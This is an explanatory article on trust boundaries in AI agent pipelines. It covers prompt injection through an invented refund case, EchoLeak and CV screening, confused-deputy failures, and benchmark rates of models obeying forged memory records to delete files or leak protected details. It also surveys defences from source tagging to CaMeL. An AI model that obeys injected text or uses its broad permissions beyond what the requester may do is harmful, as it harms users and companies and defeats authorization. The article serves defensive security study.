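# Trust boundaries in AI agent pipelines: how source, purpose and user authority get lost, and how to keep them

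## How an AI agent acts, and what gets lost on the way

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model proposes an action in writing, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result before it proposes the next action. Companies use agents to write code, sort email, answer customers and make payments. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national cyber security agencies wrote together, describes an agent as a model combined with memory, planning, and outside tools and data sources.

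Before an agent makes a payment or deletes something, some component has to decide whether the action is allowed. To decide, it needs to know who wrote the text that led to the action, what the task is, who asked for it, and what that person is allowed to do. These facts make up the action's security context. In many agents, one component fails to pass part of this context to the next. This failure is called a context loss, and most security problems peculiar to agents begin with one.

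### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software first collects general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes on the working environment, the earlier conversation and the user's new message into a list. Each message has a role, such as "developer" or "user", that indicates how much weight its content should have. A server then converts the list into tokens, which are numbers that stand for pieces of text. The model reads the resulting single sequence, called the context window, before it writes its next output.

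That output is either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given values. In Bolin's example, a call consists of the tool's name, a command, a working directory and an identifier used to match the call with its result. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The developer's code (or, for a few tools, Anthropic's servers) reads the values from the request and carries it out, for example by running a database query or sending an email.

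Many tools require a login. The software stores the password, key or access token (a digital pass that grants its holder specific permissions) and attaches it when it runs the call, so the model doesn't need to receive it.

The software then appends the tool's output to the context window and runs the model again. Bolin notes that a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. The turn ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another call. In Codex, each new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a web page the agent read at the third step is still in the context window at the thirtieth.

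### An invented example: the refund agent

In this invented example, Ana works in customer support and may refund up to €200. Her employer has given the support team an agent that reads customers' messages, looks up orders and calls a refund service. The agent logs in to that service with a service account, which is a login that belongs to a program rather than a person. Because managers use the same agent for larger cases, the service account may refund up to €5,000.

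A customer who spent €900 on an espresso machine and accessories writes that the €40 milk jug arrived cracked. Ana asks the agent to deal with the message. The software puts her request into the context window along with the company's instructions. The model writes a tool call to fetch the customer's message, and the software fetches it and adds it to the same context window. The model then writes a call for a €40 refund. The software sends the call under the service account to the refund service, which pays the customer, and the model reports to Ana that the matter is settled.

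Now suppose the customer's message also contains a sentence asking the agent to refund the full €900. If the model acts on it, every later step runs as before. The refund service compares €900 with the service account's limit of €5,000 and pays. Ana did not ask for this refund, and she had no right to make it.

### Where the facts go missing

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agent source code, draws one wherever a class of untrusted data meets a class of privileged operation, and attaches a yes-or-no question to each, such as whether a text is safe to place among trusted instructions. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, stresses two boundaries, one where outside content enters the model's context and one where model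 output passes to a program that executes it.

Identity is harder to place. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, treats it as a concern that cuts across everything an agent does, and describes the boundary crossings in most current frameworks as unguarded. Identity does run through the whole process. Yet there is a definite moment at which the user's name usually drops out, when a service receives a request under the agent's login, and for that reason it is useful to give identity a boundary of its own. That makes three:

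- The **semantic boundary** is the crossing where trusted instructions and untrusted data enter the same context window. It can lose whose text it was.
- The **operational boundary** is the crossing where text written by a model becomes the input of a program that acts. It can lose why the tool is being called.
- The **identity boundary** is the crossing where a service receives the agent's credentials in place of the user's. It can lose which person is asking, and with that what the person may do.

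In the invented case, with the €900 refund, the losses look like this:

| Crossing | Available before | Available after |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Two separate texts, one from Ana and one from a customer | One sequence of tokens, with labels that the model may or may not follow |
| Operational | Ana's request, the complaint about a €40 jug, the added sentence | A function name, an order number and "€900" |
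| Identity | Ana's login session, with a limit of €200 | The agent's service account, with a limit of €5,000 |

The missing facts often still exist somewhere. The agent's software may hold Ana's session in memory throughout the turn, but the refund service cannot use it because nobody wrote the code to send it.

### Prompt injection

The added sentence in the customer's message is a prompt injection, which is text in data that a model treats as an instruction even though the text's author has no authority to give one. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent applications, also defines prompt injection by the missing authority. The same sentence about €900 would be a proper instruction if Ana's manager typed it, so the wording alone can't show whether a text is an injection.

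The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022, when *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) shared examples by Riley Goodside in which the model was given a passage to translate and instead obeyed an order inside it. Goodside had typed both the task and the passage, so no one was harmed. With agents, the passage often comes from a stranger. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C and published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model treats that line as an instruction from the recruiter. Security engineers call this variant indirect prompt injection because the attacker has no direct access to the system.

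The title of David C's article refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. David C finds no such separation inside a language model, which only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, including the role labels. Training can make a model give those labels more weight, but can't guarantee that it always will. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way the database attack is. David C argues this from how the models work, without giving a success rate for attacks, and grants that training and marking can make them harder.

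Two details of ordinary agent software make it even harder to tell who wrote what. First, in Anthropic's interface, the output of a tool that the developer runs goes back to the model inside a user message, in a block marked as a tool result. The customer's complaint reaches the model in the same kind of message as Ana's request, and only the block's label tells them apart. Second, when the context window fills up, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version, which in an early implementation was a summary written by the model itself. If a summary like this includes a stranger's sentence, it restates the sentence in the model's own words, so a label on the original text no longer helps.

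An agent often can't do its job without reading text from strangers. One agent that Zhou and colleagues test manages clusters of servers. It has to read event messages to find out what is wrong with a cluster, but it must not treat those messages as permission to change anyone's access rights. Zhou and colleagues point out that whether an injection does damage depends on both how the model interprets the content and what the surrounding system allows.

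### From text to action

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls the tool layer, where a model's plan becomes an action visible outside, the "operational boundary". It cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that act on something instead of only reading.

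In a conventional program, the reason for an action is mostly built in. If a support website has a button marked "refund damaged item", a programmer has decided which screen leads to the refund function and which checks come first, so the function can rely on those checks. An agent can reach the same function by any route. Surapani and colleagues describe chains in which planning steps, retrieved documents, the output of other tools, work handed to a second agent, and values the model made up may come between a request like Ana's and the resulting action. The refund tool receives only an order number and an amount, so a €900 refund that Ana's manager approved looks the same as one that a customer slipped in.

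Surapani and colleagues propose keeping separate records of authority (who allowed whom to do what) and content (where each piece of text came from and where it went). A customer mailbox belongs in both records, because the agent needs permission to read it and because it supplies text from strangers. Any decision about a tool call requires both records, but the call itself doesn't include the information in either.

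The loss matters even when nobody is attacking. A model can copy the wrong order number from a list and send €40 to someone who never complained. It can also write a value that the receiving program interprets in an unexpected way, so Dehghantanha recommends that developers treat the model as an "untrusted code generator" and check its output before anything runs it. Protecting one tool also doesn't automatically protect the others. The Codex sandbox, which restricts file and network access, applies to the built-in command-line tool, but third-party tools must enforce their own limits.

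### The confused deputy

The problem at the identity boundary is older than language models. Norm Hardy described it in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, using what he called a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler collected statistics on its own use in a file in its home directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output.

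The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a licence to write to that directory. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy's paper is largely about how hard it is to say what went wrong. Making the compiler reject the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files in the directory unprotected, and blocking the whole directory would have stopped users who had a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who started it and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but soon found applications that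 needed more than two. Hardy preferred to redesign the system around "capabilities", which combine a reference to a file with permission to use it.

A confused deputy is a program with broad rights that uses them for someone who lacks those rights. The refund agent closely fits this description. Its service account corresponds to the compiler's licence, and the refund service, like Tymshare's operating system, checks a permission that is valid but belongs to the wrong party. The agent's case is worse because a model chooses its actions based on whatever text it has read, whereas Hardy's compiler wrote files for a few purposes that its programmers could list. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

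Even without hidden text, an agent can act beyond the authority of the person asking. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies imagine an agent that installs security patches and has wide rights to change files. An employee from outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and also clear the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it. In another of their scenarios, an attacker approves payments through a purchasing agent, and the audit log looks legitimate because it records the actions of a trusted agent. Ana's employer would have the same problem, because its log would record that the refund agent had paid €900.

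### Why a web request keeps the caller's name

When Ana uses an ordinary support website, her browser sends proof of her login with every request, usually in a header, a part of the message separate from the content. The server uses the header to confirm that the request is from Ana, then looks up her limit and refuses anything above €200. Nothing she types into the form changes the header. Surapani and colleagues describe conventional applications as tying permission to an authenticated user and a particular object or transaction. This approach can still fail, as it did at Tymshare, when one program calls another under its own login.

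Ana's message to the agent also travels in a web request with her login attached. The agent's software receives both the message and the login, but typically copies only the message into the context window. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* (2026) similarly contrasts a sentence with a direct request to a program, which carries the caller's identity. Adding "this is Ana" to the message would not help, because anyone can write that. More can be lost if the agent passes part of the job to a second agent. Surapani and colleagues note that the second agent may receive only a partial description of the task and call the tool with a credential that identifies the running program but no user.

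In 2026, attackers asked Meta's AI support assistant for Instagram to send password reset links for other people's accounts to email addresses the attackers controlled, and the system sent them without checking that the addresses belonged to the accounts. The attacks began around 17 April and Meta discovered them on 31 May, according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20000 accounts*. Meta reported an upper bound of 20,225 affected accounts in a filing with the Maine attorney general, which TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* also describes.

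Meta traced the failure to a bug in a separate piece of code. Stack Overflow's article describes the failure as a confused deputy problem and adds that a human support worker might have become suspicious. The two explanations are compatible. The incident is good evidence that an assistant can follow its design exactly and still give a stranger someone else's account. It is poor evidence of how easily models are fooled, because a plain web form missing the same check would have given away the same accounts.

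### Three separate losses

Fixing one boundary doesn't fix the other two. Even if the refund agent's model never again mistook a customer's text for an instruction, Ana could still ask for a €900 refund herself. The refund service would pay it because it would still check the service account's limit.

If the company instead made the service check Ana's own limit, the €900 refund would fail. But a customer who slipped in a request for €180 would still get the money, although Ana only wanted to replace a €40 jug. Even with both repairs, the model could mix up two order numbers and refund the wrong customer when Ana had made a genuine request within her limit.

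Finally, suppose the company started at the operational boundary and let the agent make refunds only on the order Ana had asked about. This would prevent the mix-up, but the injected €900 refund would still go through because it is for that order.

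## Telling the model which text may give instructions

One way to stop the customer's added sentence from causing a €900 refund is to tell the model which parts of its context window it may take instructions from. Developers label text by source, and AI companies train their models to respect the labels. Both measures work often enough to be worth using, but neither is guaranteed to work.

### How messages become one sequence

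When the refund agent's software sends its list of messages to the model, the server joins them into one text. Each message starts with a marker that gives its role and ends with a closing marker. A program called a tokenizer then turns the text into tokens. The markers usually have reserved token numbers that ordinary text never produces.

A shortened version of Ana's request could produce this sequence, with the markers described in words:

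| Order | Tokens | Who supplied them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A marker that opens a system message | Server |
| 2 | "Follow the refund policy." | Ana's employer |
| 3 | Markers that close it and open a user message | Server |
| 4 | "Please deal with the message about order 1182." | Ana |
| 5 | Markers that close it and open a tool result | Server |
| 6 | "My milk jug arrived cracked." | Customer |
| 7 | Markers that close it and open the model's reply | Server |

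The model never receives the right-hand column. For each token, it looks up an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. In a standard model, the word "refund" has the same embedding whether Ana or a customer wrote it. The network's layers then update each token's numbers using the tokens before it, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The customer's words affect those probabilities through the same calculation as Ana's.

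The markers affect the probabilities too. Training included many conversations in which the desired reply followed the system message and treated tool results as information, and the model learned to reproduce that pattern in new conversations. But it has no equivalent of an operating system's access check, which compares a request to open a file with stored permissions and blocks the request if they don't allow it.

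Software can at least protect the markers. If a customer types characters that look like a marker, a well-designed server encodes them as ordinary text, so the customer can't close the tool result early and open a false system message. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) explains that an attacker controls the words inside an untrusted text, including any claim of authority, but not the role the host assigns to it.

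Leong also tested whether four open-weight models internally represent where text comes from. Using the models' internal values, simple classifiers could tell system, user, retrieved and memory text apart with 97.5–100% accuracy. Without the role markers and delimiters, accuracy fell to chance. In a stricter test on two of the models, the classifiers also separated two phrasings of the same source, so they may have been detecting differences in wording. These tests show that formatting is easy to detect inside the models, but they give no clear evidence that the models also represent who has authority.

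### EchoLeak

In 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an organization's emails and documents. In Aim's demonstration, named EchoLeak, an outsider sends an employee an email with instructions for the assistant. Later the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot's search brings the email into the context window alongside internal documents. The model follows these instructions and writes internal information into a web address in its answer. The employee's software automatically loads the address, which sends the information to the outsider.

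Cross (2026) notes in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that the attack didn't require the employee to open the email or click on anything. The email got past a Microsoft filter meant to catch such messages. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no affected customers.

Copilot's access checks passed because the employee was entitled to read both the email and the documents. The checks did not account for the fact that a stranger had written the email. The automatic loading of the address was a separate weakness. If Microsoft had blocked it, the model could still have obeyed the email, but the information would not have left by that route.

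### Delimiters and source tags

The easiest remedies change only the text that goes into the model. A developer can put delimiters around a customer's message and add an instruction to treat everything between them as data. Delimiters mark only the two ends of a text, so in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Hines and colleagues at Microsoft also tried inserting a special character throughout the text and converting all of it into a different encoding. Both methods mark the source at every word. In the paper's tests on GPT models, the attack success rate fell from above 50% to below 2%. The methods use extra tokens, and the encoding works only if the model is capable enough to read it.

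*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller set of labels. Its framework wraps user commands and tool responses in tags that name the source, attaches codes for checking that a text is authentic and unaltered, and adds security instructions to the context window. It needs no retraining and no second model. The paper criticises earlier prompt-based defences for depending on the model's own reasoning, which makes protection uneven across models. Software can check the codes reliably, but the effect of the tags and security instructions still depends on the model's reasoning. The paper presents this "self-defense" as one of the framework's foundations.

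### Training a model to rank its sources

Labels work better if the model has learned what they mean. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize system messages over user messages, and user messages over tool outputs. They generated examples of lower-ranked instructions that either fitted or conflicted with higher-ranked ones, then rewarded the model for following the compatible instructions and for answering as if it had never seen the conflicting ones. For simplicity, they treated every instruction in a tool output as one to ignore.

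Robustness rose by up to 63% on their tests, with the largest gain against attempts to extract the system prompt. The model also became more robust to some kinds of attack that were not in its training data, but it sometimes refused harmless requests that resembled attacks. Neelou and colleagues list two other drawbacks, which are that the model's maker needs large amounts of security data and has to retrain the model.

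OpenAI's method covers several ranks of message, while *StruQ* (Chen et al., 2024) uses only two channels, one for the developer's instruction and one for data. A program places reserved delimiters around each channel and deletes any copies of those delimiters from the data. Chen and colleagues then trained the model on examples with a second instruction hidden in the data, where the correct response answered only the developer's instruction. The filter is ordinary code and deletes the copies every time, but the model learns to ignore the second instruction through training, which may fail.

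*SecAlign* (2024), a follow-up by Chen and colleagues, trains the model on pairs of responses to the same input, so that it prefers the one that follows the developer over the one that follows the injection. Both StruQ and SecAlign cut the success rate of hand-written attacks to nearly 0%. Many attacks that use an algorithm to search for effective wording still succeeded against StruQ, but SecAlign kept their success rate below 15% on the five models tested. StruQ lowered one model's score on a general test of helpfulness by about 4.5%, while SecAlign barely changed it. A company that rents a model through an API can't apply either method itself, as Neelou and colleagues point out for SecAlign, and model makers have to repeat the training as attacks change.

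A model can pass such tests for the wrong reason. Leong cites work by Li and colleagues in which models trained to resist injections had learned surface clues, such as an instruction's position in the input or the trigger words it contained. Leong also cites Geng and colleagues, who found that six models failed to enforce the hierarchy, and that appeals to authority, expertise or consensus influenced them more than the system and user roles did.

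### Separate embeddings for data

*ASIDE* (2025), by Zverev and colleagues, changes the model's input one step later, after the tokenizer. A standard model has one embedding for each word. ASIDE keeps this embedding for words in instructions and rotates it by 90 degrees for words in data. The rotation turns each pair of values (x, y) in the embedding into (−y, x) and adds no parameters to the model. Fine-tuning then trains the model to use this difference.

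Unlike a delimiter, ASIDE marks every data token as data from the first layer onwards, however long the text is. Zverev and colleagues measured the effect by placing the same extra instruction in either the instruction part or the data part. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. Models with ASIDE scored higher than ordinary versions with similar training and remained about as useful. They also did better on injection tests, although their training included no examples of attacks.

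ASIDE requires access to the model's embeddings and a new round of fine-tuning. The surrounding software also has to classify every token correctly as instruction or data. If it passes a summary of the customer's complaint as an instruction, the summary's tokens won't be rotated to mark them as data. Even with correct labels, later layers still combine instruction and data tokens, so the rotation makes the distinction clearer but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

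### What models do with conflicting instructions

Leong tested how models settle such conflicts without outside help. Leong published the study in August 2026, then released a corrected version in October and asked readers not to cite the original for its headline results. In the main experiment, a model manages files and has a tool that deletes all of them. One record in its memory says to preserve the project folder. Another record, forged by an attacker, claims special authority and orders a deletion. The system prompt tells the model to consult its memory and doesn't forbid deleting.

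One test ran a forged claim with fixed wording at least 150 times on each of 45 models. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro called the deletion tool every time. Without the forged claim, they called it in 0%, 36% and 62% of runs, respectively. The Claude models never called it in more than 2,400 trials.

A single wording says little about the average attack, so Leong also tried 50 wordings on 29 models, in 14,294 valid trials. The result depended heavily on what counted as a failure:

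| What counts as a failure | Average over models |
|---|---|
| A deletion call that names the protected folder (rule fixed in advance) | 1.21% |
| Also a call on a folder that contains it (rule chosen after seeing the data) | 12.9% |
| Any deletion call | 20.2% |

Most of the difference between the first two rows comes from models that tried to delete the folder above the protected one. On a real disk, deleting that folder and its subfolders would have removed the protected folder too. The second rule therefore seems closer to what a user would care about, though a rule chosen after the fact deserves some suspicion.

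The system prompt matters as well. In another test, the system prompt gave the model read-only access and explicitly prohibited deletion. Across 15 models, only 132 of 7,500 trials (1.76%) led to a deletion call, and GPT-4.1-mini accounted for 120 of them. That test also used new attack wordings and a different arrangement of messages, so the low rate can't be attributed to the stricter prompt alone.

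The forged record's style strongly affected some models. GPT-5.5 ignored every version with conspicuous official markings but obeyed plainer versions 81% to 100% of the time. In a related test, all ten models deleted files after a casual request that gave a reason but claimed no authority, and some did so more often than with the forged record. This test had no record protecting the files, so Leong takes the result as a sign of how readily models act on unverified memory, not as proof that they misjudge rank.

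Asking the model to check a record before acting on it doesn't reliably solve this. For GPT-4.1-mini, one version of that request reduced deletions from all 150 trials to 6. A longer version, which ended by telling the model to proceed with the user's request, left them at 150. Across ten models and both versions, 509 responses deleted files. Two other models, acting as judges, found that only 25 of those responses also described the record as fabricated or untrustworthy. The models usually failed because they treated the forgery as plausible. A model can't do much better from the text alone, because a well-made forgery can contain the same words as a genuine record.

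Leong placed hostile instructions in different channels of pre-written conversations: a memory record, a tool result, a task queue, and a memory update after two harmless turns. Averaged over 37 models, 45.2% of responses contained the unauthorised call that the instructions asked for. The average was 65.1% for OpenAI's 19 models, 43.7% for Google's ten and 0% for Anthropic's eight. Google's newer versions stayed at or below 2.5%, while its older ones reached 80–100%. When software replaced the injected text with a notice before the model read it, none of the 10,245 responses in the memory-record and tool-result cases contained the call.

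These rates are for particular set-ups, and they come from one independent researcher who didn't release the data or code. The researcher accessed the models through a gateway that returned a model name but no proof of which version had answered. The 41,455 responses in the conversation test came from only 44 different prompts. A rate of zero can also be misleading. In one arrangement of messages, Gemini 3 Flash Preview made no unauthorised deletions, but it also made none of 50 authorised ones.

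### A valid signature on a hostile instruction

A model can't verify where a memory record came from, but ordinary software can. Leong built a system that gives each legitimate record a signature-like code, computed from the record's content and a secret key. Before a record enters the context window, a program outside the model checks the code, the record's age and whether the record has already been used. The program rejected all 750 forged, altered, expired, reused and unsigned records in the test. This shows that the checks work as designed, but an attacker who studied the software might still find a mistake in it.

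The signature proves which program handed over a text and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the text's author may give instructions. If Ana's employer signed every incoming customer message, the sentence about €900 would arrive with a valid signature.

Leong tested this situation with records that a trusted program had signed even though an attacker controlled their content. Four models tried to carry out the hostile instruction in 62–100% of trials. In another test, on three models, the agent had permission to delete files in one folder, and a signed record contained an instruction to delete something there. The agent deleted it in 31 of 42 trials. The software blocked every attempt to delete files outside the folder, but within the folder it could not distinguish a deletion the user wanted from one the attacker had requested.

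Signing is still useful because it stops outsiders from forging company records. The protection is complete only if developers cover every channel, since signatures on memory records don't protect against a hostile sentence in a tool result.

### Trust labels stated in the prompt

A model may refuse a request to delete everything because it is drastic, regardless of who is asking. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a less conspicuous request. They asked models to draft a neutral product offer by filling in the values of a tool call. The prompt also contained an invented person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and an untrusted memo that claimed, with varying insistence, that the task required these details. Some prompts had no policy on using the details, while others had policies as strict as an explicit ban that outranked any memo.

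Each of five models ran once on each of the 24 combinations of memo and policy, for 120 sessions. Each cell in the table shows in how many of six sessions the model copied at least one protected detail into the tool call.

| Policy in the prompt | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
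| Use as little data as possible | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| The four details are off limits | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Off limits for this purpose and recipient, whatever a memo says | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Half of all sessions leaked, and those that did revealed an average of 3.25 of the four details. Clearer rules helped overall, reducing leaks from 20 of 30 sessions to 8. They stopped the DeepSeek models from leaking at all, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked as often under the strictest policy as under none. With six sessions per cell, such differences between models could easily be chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 also looks better than it should, because the software could read a tool call in only 14 of its 24 responses and counted the others as safe.

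The Claude results are surprising next to the zeros in Leong's study, probably because the tasks differ. A model can be very unlikely to wipe a disk and still fill in a form field that a memo calls mandatory. A builder therefore can't take a good score on one kind of injection as evidence about another.

The text around the tool call was a poor warning sign of a leak. The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions without once discussing an exception to the policy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 discussed exceptions in two thirds of its sessions and had the highest leak rate of the five models. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend checking the values in the call. Their trust labels were just words inside a single prompt, so the test doesn't show how the models would have treated a memo in a properly marked tool result.

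### Rates for current models

The companies' own tests of newer models give much lower failure rates. According to Cross, OpenAI reported on 7 October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, or about one failure in 10,000 and one in 35. The indirect figure is the relevant one for the refund agent, which reads text from strangers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap for an earlier OpenAI model, which rarely failed under direct attack but failed more often when the attack came through tools and outside content.

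In September 2026 Anthropic said Claude Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect injection. The two companies use different attacks and tasks, so readers can't use these results to rank one company's models against the other's.

A rate per attempt also understates the risk from someone who keeps trying. VentureBeat reported this effect in Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a coding setting, no attack succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, they still succeeded 57.1% of the time within 200 attempts. Newer models should do better, but repeated attempts raise the risk for them too. If GPT-6 Sol had a fixed 2.87% chance of failing at each independent attempt, an attacker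 would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. This is only a rough guide because real attempts aren't independent, and a model that resists one wording may resist a hundred similar ones.

### How far training can go

The main argument for better training is that newer models in Leong's trials tended to resist forged instructions that older models from the same company had obeyed. An automated attacker kept rewriting its attempts over 900 queries but never got Claude Sonnet 5 to make the deletion call. Training also protects every agent that uses the model, including those whose developers never thought about injection. A well-trained model may be enough protection for an agent that can only summarise web pages, since an occasional failure means a bad summary.

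One reason not to rely on telling the model which text may give instructions is that tests can understate the risk. Most report an average over existing attacks, whereas a real attacker looks for one that works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tailored attacks to twelve published defences and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time, although many had originally reported failure rates near zero.

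Results can also differ between versions of a provider's servers. In one test condition, GPT-4.1 made the deletion call in 16 of 74 trials on one version and in 1 of 126 on another. Leong therefore advises developers to treat any measured rate as a snapshot and to test again after each change of model or configuration, though a developer who rents a model may not learn of such a change.

Even a model that always knew who wrote each word would have to judge the purpose of the task too. The complaint about the €40 jug and the sentence about €900 come from the same customer, in the same message, so a ranking by source gives both the same low authority. But the agent should act on the complaint because Ana asked it to, and should ignore the added sentence because it goes beyond what she asked.

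Whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on how much damage one failure does and how many attempts an attacker gets. Anyone can write to a support address hundreds of times, and each successful attack would cost Ana's employer €900. A developer in this situation needs a limit that holds even when the model is fooled. The CaMeL design has such a limit, because untrusted data can't change the program that the agent runs.

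## Keeping untrusted text out of the agent's decisions

Even a well-trained model will sometimes follow instructions in untrusted text, so some designs limit what can happen when it does. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) give the principle behind these designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so each of their designs restricts what the agent can do.

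### Fixing the plan before reading

In a plan-then-execute design, the model plans its tool calls using only the user's request and the list of tools. Software then runs only those calls. Text that arrives during the run can fill in values the plan left open, but it can't add a call.

Suppose a customer writes about order 1182 and asks for a €150 refund to the account on file. Ana asks the agent only to summarize the message. Issuing the refund would be wrong only because Ana didn't ask for it. Most other checks would let it through, because €150 is below her €200 limit, the order number is right and the money would go to the account on file.

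In an ordinary agent, the model chooses its next step after reading the message, and may then write a refund call. With a fixed plan, the model has made its choice before the message arrives:

1. Fetch the message about order 1182.
2. Summarise it.
3. Show the summary to Ana.

A model still reads the customer's request in step 2, and it may write a refund call. But the software treats everything the model writes in that step as summary text and doesn't look for tool calls there, so no call reaches the refund service. The customer can't change this by rewording the message or trying again.

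The customer can still tamper with the summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reads today's calendar and emails the schedule to the user's boss. An instruction hidden in the calendar can't add a tool call or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says. In Ana's case, the summary might include a false claim that a manager has approved the €150, and Ana might then make the refund herself.

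The plan is also only as trustworthy as the request it is based on. If Ana pastes the customer's message into her request, the model reads the message while planning, so the message can influence the plan.

### One model to plan, another to read

A fixed list of calls suits short tasks, but in longer ones the planning model may need to keep working after the data has arrived. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a way to allow this. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes things between them.

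For Ana's summary, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the message. The controller stores the text under a name such as $VAR1 and returns only the name. When the privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1, the controller sends the text to the quarantined model and stores the output as $VAR2. The privileged model then instructs the controller to show $VAR2 to Ana, without ever receiving the text of the message or the summary.

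Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to pick its answer from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then confirm that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model. Any freer answer could contain the attacker's instruction.

Willison also called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes the software more complicated and the assistant less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake lets raw text reach the privileged model.

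Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains a further weakness that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind found. A user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and anyone who can write in the notes may be able to make the model return a different one. The agent then uses the correct tool to send the requested document, but it goes to the wrong person.

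### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which is designed to close this gap. CaMeL keeps the two models and also records where every value came from.

The privileged model first turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. If the user wants to send Bob a reminder, and Bob's address is in the latest email, the program might look like this:

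```
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(to=address, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls itself. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the interpreter treats the quarantined model as a function. It passes in text, gets back a value of a set type, such as an email address, and stores that value in a variable. An instruction hidden in the email can change the value of "address", but it cannot reach the model that wrote the program.

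The interpreter attaches labels, which CaMeL calls capabilities, to each value to record its sources and who may read it. A value derived from another inherits its labels, so "address" counts as coming from the email's sender even though a model produced it.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a short Python function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. For Bob's reminder, Willison suggests policies that work as follows:

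| Line of the program | Label on the result | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the latest email | From an outside sender | Always allow |
| Extract Bob's address | From the same outside sender | None, because the quarantined model has no tools |
| Send the reminder | – | Allow if the user already trusts the address, otherwise ask the user |

Ana's summary needs a three-line program with no refund call, so the policies add little. They matter when a program passes values from outside to a powerful call.

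The split also helps protect the user's privacy. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so a small model on the user's own computer can read the emails. The company that hosts the planning model then never sees them.

### Where CaMeL's guarantee ends

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) confirms mathematically that an injection in a dual-model agent can't add a call. It can only make an answer wrong, which the plan then uses. Labels limit the damage, but they miss some leaks if they follow only the data. Suppose a program sends one harmless message if a secret number is 1 and a different harmless message if it is 0. Neither message contains the number, but anyone who sees which one was sent learns it. To catch this, the interpreter also has to track which values decided the branch.

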